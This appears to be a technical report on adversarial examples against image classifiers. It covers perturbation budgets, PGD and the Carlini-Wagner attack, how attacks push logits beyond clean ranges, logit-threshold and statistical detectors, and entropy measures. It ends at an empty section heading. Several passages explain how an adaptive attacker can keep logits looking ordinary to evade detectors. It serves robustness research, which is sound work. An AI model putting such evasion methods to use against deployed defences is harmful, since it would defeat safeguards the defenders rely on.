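# Adversarial perturbation budgets and the gap between adversarial and clean classifier outputs

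## Classifier outputs, perturbation budgets and how attacks search

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Image classifiers are the best-studied case. For example, changing the pixels of a cat photograph by amounts too small to see can make a network that had labelled it correctly label it a dog. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this manipulation of inputs to a finished model an evasion attack, while most research papers call it an "adversarial attack".

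Without a limit on changes to the input, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, the largest change to the input that the attack may make. They have mostly not limited the classifier's outputs. An attack can stay within its budget at every pixel and still push the classifier's scores to values that no unmodified photograph produces. Some attacks therefore must also satisfy an output constraint, which requires the scores on attacked images to stay close to the scores on ordinary ones. This makes it harder for an attack to succeed, and it is not obvious how much robustness a classifier demonstrates by resisting an attack constrained in this way.

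### From pixels to a label

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers: one brightness value per pixel if it is grey, three (red, green, blue) if it is in colour. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scale these values to lie between 0 and 1 and call the whole list x. The network passes x through its layers and ends with one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, Z(x). A last function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

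$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The label is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit.

Suppose a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and truck, gives a photograph the logits 4, 2 and −1. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.39 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. The label is "cat", and the confidence, meaning the softmax probability of the predicted class, is 0.876.

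The margin of a class is its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. Here the cat margin is 2, the dog margin is −2 and the truck margin is −5. On the decision boundary between cat and dog, the two logits are equal and both margins are zero. An attacker who wants the classifier to output "dog" therefore has to raise the dog margin from −2 to just above zero.

Confidence is a poor guide to how unusual an output is, because the softmax discards information. Adding 10 to every logit in the example gives 14, 12 and 9 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The softmax also flattens out near 1, so margins of 10 and 40 both give a confidence of 1.00 after rounding, though one may be routine for the network and the other unheard of. Comparing attacked images with clean inputs (inputs that no attacker has modified) therefore requires looking at the logits. It also has to be done separately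 for each class, since ordinary "cat" outputs differ greatly from ordinary "truck" outputs. Below, "clean output distribution" means the distribution of a classifier's outputs on clean inputs, usually taken separately for each predicted class.

### What a budget of 8/255 allows

Write δ for the perturbation, the list of changes to the pixel values. Two ways of measuring its size dominate the field:

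$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. If three values move by 0.03, −0.02 and 0.01, the ℓ∞ norm is 0.03 and the ℓ2 norm is about 0.037. The budget ε caps whichever norm the experimenter has chosen.

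An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is by far the most common setting in the rest of this report. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that digital images often store each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 1/255 of the range is the smallest difference the file can record. The budget is eight of those steps, or about 3% of the range. An attack can change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, but it can only change a red value of 3 to something from 0 to 11, because the result still has to be a valid image.

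An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows every value in the image to change by up to 8/255 at once. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class test set, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. If all of them change by the full 8/255, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation is 1.74. You can infer little about an ε in one norm from an ε in the other unless you also know the size of the image.

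Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes are enough. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, then moving each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. With 3,072 values, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the increase is nearly 1. No single pixel changes visibly, but the total increase grows with the number of pixels. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in the same way.

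These norms don't capture everything attackers can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls the norm-bounded setting highly limited, but defends it because it defines a precise question and because a classifier that fails under tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too.

### Two problems an attack can solve

Given a norm, an attacker can fix the budget and search for the worst outcome, or fix the outcome and search for the smallest perturbation that achieves it. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) sort attacks into these two families in *Evaluating the Evaluators*.

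| | Fixed-budget attack | Minimum-norm attack |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | $\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y)$ | $\min_{\delta}\; \lVert\delta\rVert_p$ |
| Subject to | $\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon$ and $x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$ | $C(x+\delta) \ne y$ and $x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$ |
| Solution | The most damaging image within the budget | The nearest misclassified image |

Here y is the correct label, C(x) is the label the classifier assigns, and L is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. For the cat photograph above, it is −log 0.876, or 0.13. If the cat probability fell to 0.01, it would be 4.6. Both problems also have targeted versions, where the attacker wants one particular wrong class t.

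An exact minimum-norm solution lies on the decision boundary, where the classifier's margin is about zero, but a fixed-budget attack can continue past the boundary.

### Projected gradient descent

Neither problem has a formula for its solution, so attacks search. Goodfellow and colleagues did it in one step: compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, keep only the sign of each entry, and move every pixel value by ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

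$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{k}, y)\right)$$

where α is the step size and Π is the projection. One run goes like this.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Run the current image through the network and compute the gradient, which gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose.
3. Move each value up or down by α, according to the sign of its gradient.
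4. Project: pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit, and clip anything below 0 or above 1.
5. Go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0–255 scale. The random start might move a red value from 120 in the photograph to 123. If its gradient stays positive, the value rises to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. It stays at 128 unless the gradient's sign flips.

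Each run climbs to a local peak of the loss, but a much higher peak could lie elsewhere in the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues looked for one by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks they found were far apart in the allowed region but had very similar loss values. From this, they concluded that an attack using only gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist. The result is good evidence for the networks they tested, but PGD can still fail on a network whose gradients are misleading.

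Each PGD step tries to increase the loss, regardless of whether the image has already crossed the decision boundary. If the label flips from cat to dog after four of twenty steps, the loss can still rise, so the remaining sixteen steps continue to push it up. This can make the logits more extreme than those of any clean image.

### The Carlini–Wagner loss and κ

Minimum-norm attacks face a different difficulty. "The label must be t" is a yes-or-no condition, and a gradient method cannot follow it downhill. Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition with a penalty f and minimised a weighted sum, ‖δ‖² + c·f(x+δ), in their ℓ2 attack. They ran a binary search for the constant c, because the best results usually came from the smallest c that still produced the target label. They also compared seven candidates for f. The best gave perturbations about a third the size of those from the worst, and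 the one they built their attacks on works directly on the logits:

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The inner part, the best rival logit minus the target logit, is the target's margin with its sign reversed. For the photograph with logits 4, 2 and −1 and the target "dog", this is 4 − 2 = 2. As the search raises the dog logit and lowers the cat logit, f falls and reaches 0 on the boundary.

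The parameter κ is the margin the attack aims for, measured in logits. With κ = 0, the outer maximum stops f from falling any further once the input reaches the boundary. The attack can then only reduce the size of the perturbation, so it settles at the boundary. With κ = 5, f keeps falling until dog leads by 5 logits, after which a larger margin doesn't reduce f.

Carlini and Wagner wanted large values of κ because adversarial examples made on one network often fool another, and strongly misclassified ones do so more reliably. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the share of examples made on one ordinary network that also fooled a second ordinary network rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the second network was defended with defensive distillation, they needed κ = 40.

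The effect of a given κ depends on the scale of the network's logits, which distillation inflates. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average on the ordinary network and 482 on the distilled one. A lead of 20 would therefore be very large on the ordinary network and small on the distilled one. κ also controls only the difference between two logits, so it does not set their overall level. For example, logits of 4, 2 and −1 have the same differences as logits of 14, 12 and 9.

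The loss can be used with different search methods. Mądry and colleagues used it in PGD, as a fixed-budget attack. On MNIST, their defended network had 93.9% accuracy against a version with κ = 50 and 94.0% against the ordinary version. The results would be expected to be close, because an image counts as misclassified as soon as the margin crosses zero, and pushing it further does not change the measured accuracy.

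### Keeping score

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack flips 540 of those 900. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) defines attack success rate over the images that were correct before the attack, which gives 540 out of 900, or 60%. Robust accuracy is the share of the full test set that stays correct, 360 out of 1,000, or 36%. The formula in Cinà and colleagues divides by the whole dataset and counts the 100 images that were already wrong as successes, which gives 640 out of 1,000, or 64%. Papers do not always state which denominator they use.

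The 36% is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, which is the share of images that the classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can check every perturbation. The attack found no misclassified version of the 360 surviving images, but a better attack might. Cinà and colleagues compared versions of the same attacks from different software libraries, scoring each by how near it came to the best result that any tested attack achieved. On CIFAR-10, a popular attack called APGD scored 90.9% in one library's version and 26% in another's. A developer who used the weaker version would have judged the classifier to be much more robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends running several attacks and taking the most successful one for each image, which partly guards against this error.

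Adversarial training is the standard way to raise robust accuracy. At each training step the developer attacks the current network and trains it on the attacked images:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the same fixed-budget problem, and the outer minimum is over the network's parameters θ. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained this way with the one-step attack, which cut one MNIST network's error rate on adversarial images from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence on the remaining errors was still 81.4%. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack at ε = 8, and its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with normal training. These results are old, but Jung and Szyller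 still include the method among the defences they test.

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and rejects inputs that look adversarial. Its true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it rejects, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it rejects. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, since one that rejects everything has a perfect true positive rate. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) examines a detector that caught 99% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images at a false positive rate of 1%. At those rates, if 1,000 images in a stream of a million are adversarial, a detector rejects 990 of them along with 9,990 clean images.

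A detector's test results also depend on which adversarial images it faced. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence, after the defender has finished specifying it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues regard tests without adaptive attacks as nearly useless, because existing attacks are tuned to existing defences and may fail on a new one for incidental reasons. Defenders' own adaptive tests can also miss weaknesses, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* by breaking thirteen published defences whose developers had attempted such tests. Against a detector, an adaptive attack has to both produce a wrong label and evade detection. If the detector inspects logits, the attacker therefore has a reason to keep them looking ordinary.

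### Three meanings of a typical output

"Ordinary" has several possible meanings here, and an output may fit one but not another. Five invented clean images and one attacked image, all of which a classifier labels "dog", are enough to show this.

| Image | Cat logit | Dog logit | Truck logit | Distance from clean average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 1 | 4 | 9 | −2 | 4.6 |
| Clean 2 | −2 | 9 | 4 | 4.6 |
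| Clean 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean 4 | −2 | 11 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Clean 5 | 0 | 11 | −2 | 2.2 |
| Attacked | 4 | 9 | 4 | 5.7 |

The loosest meaning is that each number lies within the range seen for the class. *Outside the Box* (2019) builds monitors on this idea. For each class, it records the lowest and highest value of every neuron in a chosen layer. These ranges define a box, and the monitor accepts whatever falls inside it. In the table, the cat and truck logits run from −2 to 4 and the dog logit from 9 to 11. The attacked image is inside the box. Its margin of 5 is not unusual either, since two of the clean images have the same margin.

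Yet no clean image looks like it, because some of the dogs are a little cat-like and some a little truck-like, but none is both. A box records the limits of each number separately, not which values occur together, so its corners may contain no real data. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) gives an example of a single box that encloses an abnormal input for a similar reason, and suggests covering the data with two smaller boxes. *Outside the Box* also uses several boxes per class.

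A second meaning is closeness to the average logit vector of the class. The average in the table is 0, 10, 0. The farthest clean output is 4.6 away from it and the attacked output is 5.7 away, so a rule that accepts only distances seen on clean images rejects the attacked output. OpenMax, a method by Bendale and Boult for spotting objects of unknown classes, also starts from the mean activation vector of each class. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) describes this vector as an average over the training images that the network classified correctly.

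In the strictest sense, a set of outputs is typical if a statistical test cannot distinguish it from a set of clean outputs. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) builds detectors of this kind. The defender keeps a reference pool of clean images, collects a batch of incoming ones, and computes a number that measures how different the two groups are. To see how large that number could be by chance, the defender shuffles the two groups together, splits them at random many times and recomputes it for each split. The defender then sets the alarm threshold according to the false-alarm rate they will tolerate. This detector can easily detect a batch of twenty images with logits near 4, 9, 4, because the average cat logit is 4 when it should be 0.

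But an attacker could send twenty images that all have logits of exactly 0, 10, 0. Each image's logits would be inside the box and exactly on the class average, but the batch would be clearly abnormal because the logits of clean dog images vary. Zhou and colleagues point out more generally that attacked images can differ from clean ones in spread while having the same average, and that the usual test statistic, maximum mean discrepancy, is poor at detecting this. They use features from the layer just before the logits, but the same reasoning applies.

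Whether adversarial batches can be distinguished from clean ones therefore always depends on the test and the number of images. In one experiment, the usual statistic flagged 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images, but only 59% of batches of 20. A detector that also measures spread caught nearly every adversarial batch of ten at ε = 4/255.

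## Why ordinary attacks produce outputs unlike clean ones

A fixed-budget attack such as PGD keeps raising its loss after the label has changed, and the optimisation problem sets no limit on the logits. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019) uses the term "over-optimised adversarial examples" for images pushed so far past the boundary that their logits exceed those of any clean input. How far an image moves past the boundary depends on the budget, the network's sensitivity to the image's pixels, and the loss.

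### How far a budget can move the margin

Take the simplest possible classifier, one in which the margin of the wrong class is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x + b. As in the linear argument by Goodfellow and colleagues, the attacker does best by moving every pixel value by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so the largest margin within an ℓ∞ budget is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; w\cdot(x+\delta) + b \;=\; w\cdot x + b + \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1, \qquad \lVert w \rVert_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |w_i|$$

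If every weight has size 1, ‖w‖₁ is the number of pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so ε = 8/255 can move the margin by up to 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96. A 224 × 224 colour image, a standard input size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 values, so the same ε can move the margin by up to about 4,700.

96 is large compared with the top logit's lead over the runner-up on clean images. *ADS-C* (2026) found a median lead of 14.4 on CIFAR-10, with one image in ten above 21.0. If the correct class leads by 14.4 and the attacker faces the linear classifier above, the attack reaches the decision boundary after using about 15% of the budget. By the end of the budget, the wrong class leads by about 82, almost four times the 21.0 that only one clean image in ten exceeds.

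In real networks, the shift grows more slowly than the number of pixel values, mainly because weights shrink as the number of inputs grows. Designers usually start each neuron's weights at random with a variance of one over its number of inputs, which keeps signals at a steady size from layer to layer. With d pixel values, a typical weight is then about 1/√d, and the shift is ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d. At ε = 8/255 this gives 1.7 for CIFAR-10 and 12 for the larger photograph, so 49 times as many pixel values produce only seven times the shift. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves the same square-root growth for most common architectures before training. In its experiments, the dependence on image size persisted after both normal and adversarial training, though stronger regularisation weakened it.

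But 1.7 is too low for a trained network. A shift of that size could not overturn a lead of 14.4, yet *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that PGD at 8/255 cut an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 90.5% to zero. Training must make networks much more sensitive than they were at the start. Consistent with this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the last few points of accuracy come with a considerable increase in the network's gradients.

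Attacks on a real network differ from the linear case in two more ways. The network's gradient changes as the image changes, so pixel changes whose effects add up near the original photograph may stop adding up further away. Some pixels are also already near black or white, so they can't move much further in that direction. The linear formula explains why drift is possible, but it doesn't predict how much a given network will show.

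### What each loss rewards once the label has changed

The loss determines whether an attack uses that room. Suppose there are only two classes, and let m be the margin of the wrong class over the correct one. An untargeted attack maximises the cross-entropy of the correct class, log(1 + eᵐ). The slope of this function is eᵐ/(1 + eᵐ), which is the probability of the wrong class. A targeted attack minimises the cross-entropy of the wrong class, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), whose slope is equal in size to the probability of the correct class. If an attack maximises the margin itself, the slope is 1 everywhere.

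| Margin of the wrong class | Probability of the wrong class | Gain per unit of margin, untargeted cross-entropy | Gain, targeted cross-entropy | Gain, raw margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.9933 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.000000002 | 1 |

Cross-entropy saturates when confidence nears 1, which the table shows can happen at two different moments. In an untargeted attack it happens at the start, while the network is still sure of the right answer. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) demonstrates this on a published CIFAR-10 defence whose logits were so large that the gradient rounded to zero for almost every pixel value, so PGD made no progress. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which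 changes no label, made the attack work much better. Once an untargeted attack is past the boundary, the loss no longer saturates, and the reward for extra margin stays close to its maximum until the budget runs out.

In a targeted attack, the gradient fades as the target's probability approaches 1. *S$^4$ST* (2024) gives the gradient for many classes. It raises the target's logit in proportion to 1 minus the target's probability and lowers each rival's logit in proportion to that rival's probability, so all of these terms go to zero together. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) describes how the margin climbs quickly and then flattens as a result. This hinders attackers who want examples that also fool other networks, and both papers discuss losses that keep the margin growing.

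*Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) compared the losses by running targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs for 250 steps against ResNet-50, a widely used image network. Under cross-entropy, the target class's logit rose to a limit and stopped. Under a loss that maximises the target logit, it had no such limit. Cross-entropy was still the quickest way to change the label. With steps of equal size, it needed 55 on average, while the logit loss needed 80. The initial cross-entropy gradient both lowers the current class's logit and raises the target's, whereas the logit loss only raises the target's.

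PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, so a gradient of 0.000001 produces the same step as a gradient of 1. This gets around the fading only until the computer rounds the gradient to zero, which Ozbulak and colleagues say happens at around 10⁻⁸ in single-precision arithmetic. With two classes, 1 minus the target's probability falls to 10⁻⁸ at a margin of about 18, which is not unusual for a clean CIFAR-10 image. A targeted cross-entropy attack may therefore stall while its margin still looks normal, while an untargeted one on the same network may continue beyond that margin. The Carlini–Wagner loss stops at whatever margin κ the attacker sets.

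The losses also affect the logits of classes other than the predicted one. Untargeted cross-entropy pushes the correct class's logit down, with a force that approaches its maximum as that class's probability approaches zero. Xuan, Zhu and Li (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Robustness Through Adversarial Logit Update*, report that in 99.69% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 the true class's logit fell more than any other, while the logits of classes other than the true and adversarial ones barely changed. An attacker can add a penalty to avoid this pattern. Xuan, Zhu and Li say that in their experience such attacks take more computation and succeed less often, but they give no figures.

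### How the softmax hides the drift

None of this is visible in the classifier's confidence. Ozbulak and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of an arctic fox and three altered versions, all classified by ResNet-50.

| Image | Label | Top logit | Second logit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Arctic fox | about 20 | about 5 | 0.99 |
| Attacked, mildest | Radio | about 100 | about 10 | 1 |
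| Attacked, further | Radio | about 500 | about 12 | 1 |
| Attacked, furthest | Radio | about 4,000 | about 40 | 1 |

The fox image first appeared a year earlier in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem, 2018), which also reports the highest logits that genuine images from the ImageNet validation set produced on this network. The maximum was about 52 across all classes and about 23 for the class "radio". All three attacked images have logits more than four times the maximum for "radio".

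However, these attacks had no perturbation budget. According to the appendix to the 2018 paper, the only constraint was that the result be a valid image, with pixel values from 0 to 255. (That 4,000 is close to the 4,700 of the linear example is a coincidence.) Ozbulak and colleagues add that including a distance term in the attack would not change the logits. That can't be right in general for a hard budget, because shrinking the region an attack may search can only lower the highest logit in it or leave it unchanged. The fox example shows what the softmax can conceal, but it is weak evidence about what happens at 8/255.

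Softmax confidence hides large margins because of rounding. Mathematically, the confidence is always below 1, but a computer stores a limited number of digits. In single precision, with two classes, the stored confidence becomes exactly 1 once the margin passes about 17, and it stays there however much the top logit grows. At least a tenth of the clean CIFAR-10 images that *ADS-C* measured also have margins above 17.

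In a later experiment, Ozbulak and colleagues tracked 1,000 attacked images through 100 steps each, using the Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 40 and an iterated sign attack, which works like PGD without the random start. With both attacks, confidence jumped to 100% after a few steps while the top logit kept rising, though it rose less with the sign attack.

Softmax can also assign moderate confidence to an extreme output. If an attacker raises two logits together, to 500 and 499.6, while the rest stay near zero, the confidence is 0.60. The margin between the top two logits is only 0.4, so a check for excessive margins would miss the attack too. Only the level of the logits reveals it. In the 2018 experiments, two-class attacks of this kind kept confidence near 0.6 throughout, even as the images became steadily more effective at fooling a second network.

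### A threshold on the top logit

If over-optimised examples have logits that no clean image reaches, a defender can reject them with a single comparison. Ozbulak and colleagues set a separate threshold for each class, using the top logits of the training images that the network classifies correctly. Let Q₁ be the value that a quarter of these logits fall below and Q₃ the value that three quarters fall below. Their difference is the interquartile range, IQR. The detector rejects an input if its top logit exceeds

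$$T = Q_3 + k \cdot \mathrm{IQR}$$

Suppose for "dog" Q₁ is 12 and Q₃ is 18, so the IQR is 6. The threshold is 18 + 3 × 6 = 36 with k = 3, and 41.4 with k = 3.9. A photograph with a top logit of 20 passes under both thresholds, and an attacked image with a top logit of 100 fails under both. An attacked image at 40 fails with k = 3 but passes with k = 3.9.

They chose quartiles because the distributions of clean logits had different shapes for different classes, datasets and networks, and because a few extreme values barely move a quartile. The method needs one pass over the training set and almost no computation afterwards. It also raises few false alarms:

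| Dataset and network | False alarms, k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | Smallest k with none | Share of logit range above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.1% | 0.004% | 0% | 0% | 2.2 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, extended LeNet-5 | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.07% | 0.01% | 4.9 | 68% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.004% | 4.6 | 75% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.009% | 0% | 3.9 | 79% |
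| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.001% | 4.9 | 89% |

Statisticians conventionally use k = 3 to mark extreme outliers. At that setting, the highest rate of rejected genuine images is 0.07%, or 35 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For their main experiments, Ozbulak and colleagues chose the smallest k that rejected no genuine image in the training and test sets combined. New photographs could still be rejected.

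The last column is easy to misread. To obtain it, they generated 500 attacked images per class (for ten classes of each dataset) and kept only the highest logit that any of them reached. They then worked out what fraction of the distance from zero to that maximum lies above the threshold, and averaged over classes:

$$D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{c=1}^{M} \frac{g_c^{\max} - T_c}{g_c^{\max}}$$

For the "dog" threshold of 41.4 and a highest attacked logit of 200, the fraction is (200 − 41.4)/200, or 79%. This is the share of the range from 0 to 200 that lies above the threshold. If one of the 500 attacked images had a logit of 200 and the other 499 had logits of 30, the fraction would still be 79%, but the detector would catch only one attack. The paper's caption describes the fraction as an approximate proportion of the adversarial examples detected, which the formula does not support. The fraction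 also rises when an attack produces a higher maximum logit, even if the detector is unchanged. A defender needs the true positive rate against attacks at a stated budget, which these percentages don't provide.

The logits are better evidence about image size. The highest attacked logit rose by a factor of 7 from MNIST to CIFAR-10 and by a factor of 200 from MNIST to ImageNet, and Ozbulak and colleagues attribute this to resolution. The theory above also predicts an increase, but no simple rule fits both factors. An ImageNet input has 192 times as many values as an MNIST digit, so growth in proportion to the number of values would come close to the factor of 200, while the square-root law predicts only 14. A CIFAR-10 input has 3.9 times as many values as an MNIST digit, so both rules predict less than the observed factor of 7. The network changed along with the dataset, so the comparison mixes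 the effect of resolution with the effects of architecture and the scale of each network's logits. Even at the same resolution of 224 × 224 pixels, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 give different shares.

Ozbulak and colleagues concede that the threshold has a more basic weakness. An attacker who knows about the detector can stay below T by adding a cap on the logits to the attack, which they call easy to do. They recommend the threshold as a cheap first filter in front of other defences. It does force the attacker to satisfy one more condition, though they did not measure how much extra perturbation this requires. The filter may work well against ordinary attacks that don't limit the logits, but whether that counts as robustness is a separate dispute.

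### Networks trained on attacked images

All the clean distributions so far come from normally trained networks, and adversarial training changes them a good deal. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 both ways on CIFAR-10. The normal version had 94.5% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, while the adversarially trained version had 74.0% and 41.5%. The adversarially trained network's top logits were lower on average, with a long tail of high values. The gap between its top two logits was most often close to zero and seldom above five.

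Part of the explanation is that cross-entropy penalizes confident errors heavily. In the two-class case, an image that the network gets wrong by a margin of 10 has a cross-entropy of 10, while one it gets right by the same margin has a cross-entropy of 0.00005. During adversarial training, the attacks keep succeeding on many images. If they succeed on half of them, a network with margins of ±10 has an average loss of 5, while one that puts every image exactly on the boundary has a loss of only 0.69. Small logits therefore give a lower loss as long as the attacks keep succeeding.

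For images on which the network has learned to resist attacks, training pushes the logits in the opposite direction. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proves that the adversarial training loss has no minimum at any finite logits, and approaches zero only as the correct class's margins go to infinity. Both effects appear in the measurements. Seguin and colleagues found that late in training, the top logits on training images became high and symmetrical, much like those of a normal network, while those on test images stayed low and skewed.

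Ozbulak and colleagues compute the interquartile threshold from training images. On a robust network that has reached this late stage, the threshold would be far above what unseen clean images produce, so the outputs for attacked images could shift a long way without crossing it. The clean output distribution has to be measured on images the network did not train on.

A lead of 10 is also routine on the normal network but rare on the robust one. Seguin and colleagues found that a large lead strongly indicated that the robust network's answer would survive an attack, but indicated nothing about whether the normal network's would. The two kinds of network also differ in which images they are confident about. When the researchers ranked the images of each class by confidence, 11.8% of them differed in rank by more than half the list between a normal and a robust network, compared with about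 1.1% between two robust ones. Robust networks were more confident about images of objects on plain backgrounds.

Small logits are not enough to make a network robust. Earlier defences that penalised large logits mostly failed unless they also perturbed the training inputs. Seguin and colleagues also trained second networks to copy a robust network's logits, which passes on some of its robustness. They found that slight changes to those logits could weaken or remove the robustness passed on.

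### The entropy of attacked outputs

Several recent papers describe attacked outputs by their entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when the classifier puts all the probability on one class and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. On clean images, classifiers make few errors when entropy is low. Ma and colleagues found that on PGD images the error rate stays high even at very low entropy, so the network is confident in many of its wrong predictions. They also found, across seven attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, that stronger attacks produced outputs with lower entropy.

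That second finding is less informative than it sounds, because they measure an attack's strength by the classification loss. Once an input crosses the decision boundary, a larger margin for the wrong class both raises the loss and lowers the entropy. With two classes, a margin of 2 gives a loss of 2.13 and an entropy of 0.37, and a margin of 5 gives a loss of 5.01 and an entropy of 0.04. The correlation does confirm that most common attacks keep perturbing the input after the label flips.

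Entropy is a poor way to tell attacked images from clean ones, though, because it depends on the softmax and flattens out just as confidence does. Clean images also mostly have low entropy. The filter in Ma and colleagues' own defence accepts an input as clean when both its entropy and a second, unrelated loss are low.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, But Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, measure entropy on partly covered images rather than whole ones, and get a seemingly opposite result: attacked CIFAR-10 images have higher entropy than clean ones. They slide a dark square across each image, classify every partly covered version, and average the entropies. Attacked images tend to lose their label when partly covered, while clean ones tend to keep it. Four of the nine attacks they tried gave values close to those of clean images: PGD, two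 close relatives of it, and a patch-based variant of the sign attack. All four take repeated steps to increase a loss. A plausible reason is that these steps push images so far into the wrong class that they stay there even when the square covers part of the perturbation. If so, over-optimisation makes an attack easier to detect from the logits but also helps it pass an occlusion test.

High entropy after an attack can also mean that the attack got stuck. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) compared normally trained classifiers with ones trained by reinforcement learning, in which the network guesses a label and gets a reward if the guess is right. They describe typical probabilities for a wrong answer as roughly 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98 from the normal network, and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 from the reinforcement-trained one.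 On CIFAR-10, the reinforcement-trained network kept 56% accuracy under PGD, against 5% for the normal one, but most of that advantage disappeared under other attacks. An attack that uses no gradients cut both networks to about 12%, and adversarial images made on the normal network cut the reinforcement-trained one to 8%. Its mild outputs under PGD came from gradients that were too small and erratic for the attack to follow.

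In Ma and colleagues' data, DeepFool is the only attack that does not produce overconfident outputs. It searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary and leaves the image there, where the output has comparatively high entropy. Such outputs are also unusual for clean images, at least on a normally trained network, since only 2.4% of the clean CIFAR-10 images in *ADS-C* had a lead below 1. A ceiling on the logits cannot detect these outputs because their top logit is, if anything, too low.

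## Attacks aimed at the typical logits of a class

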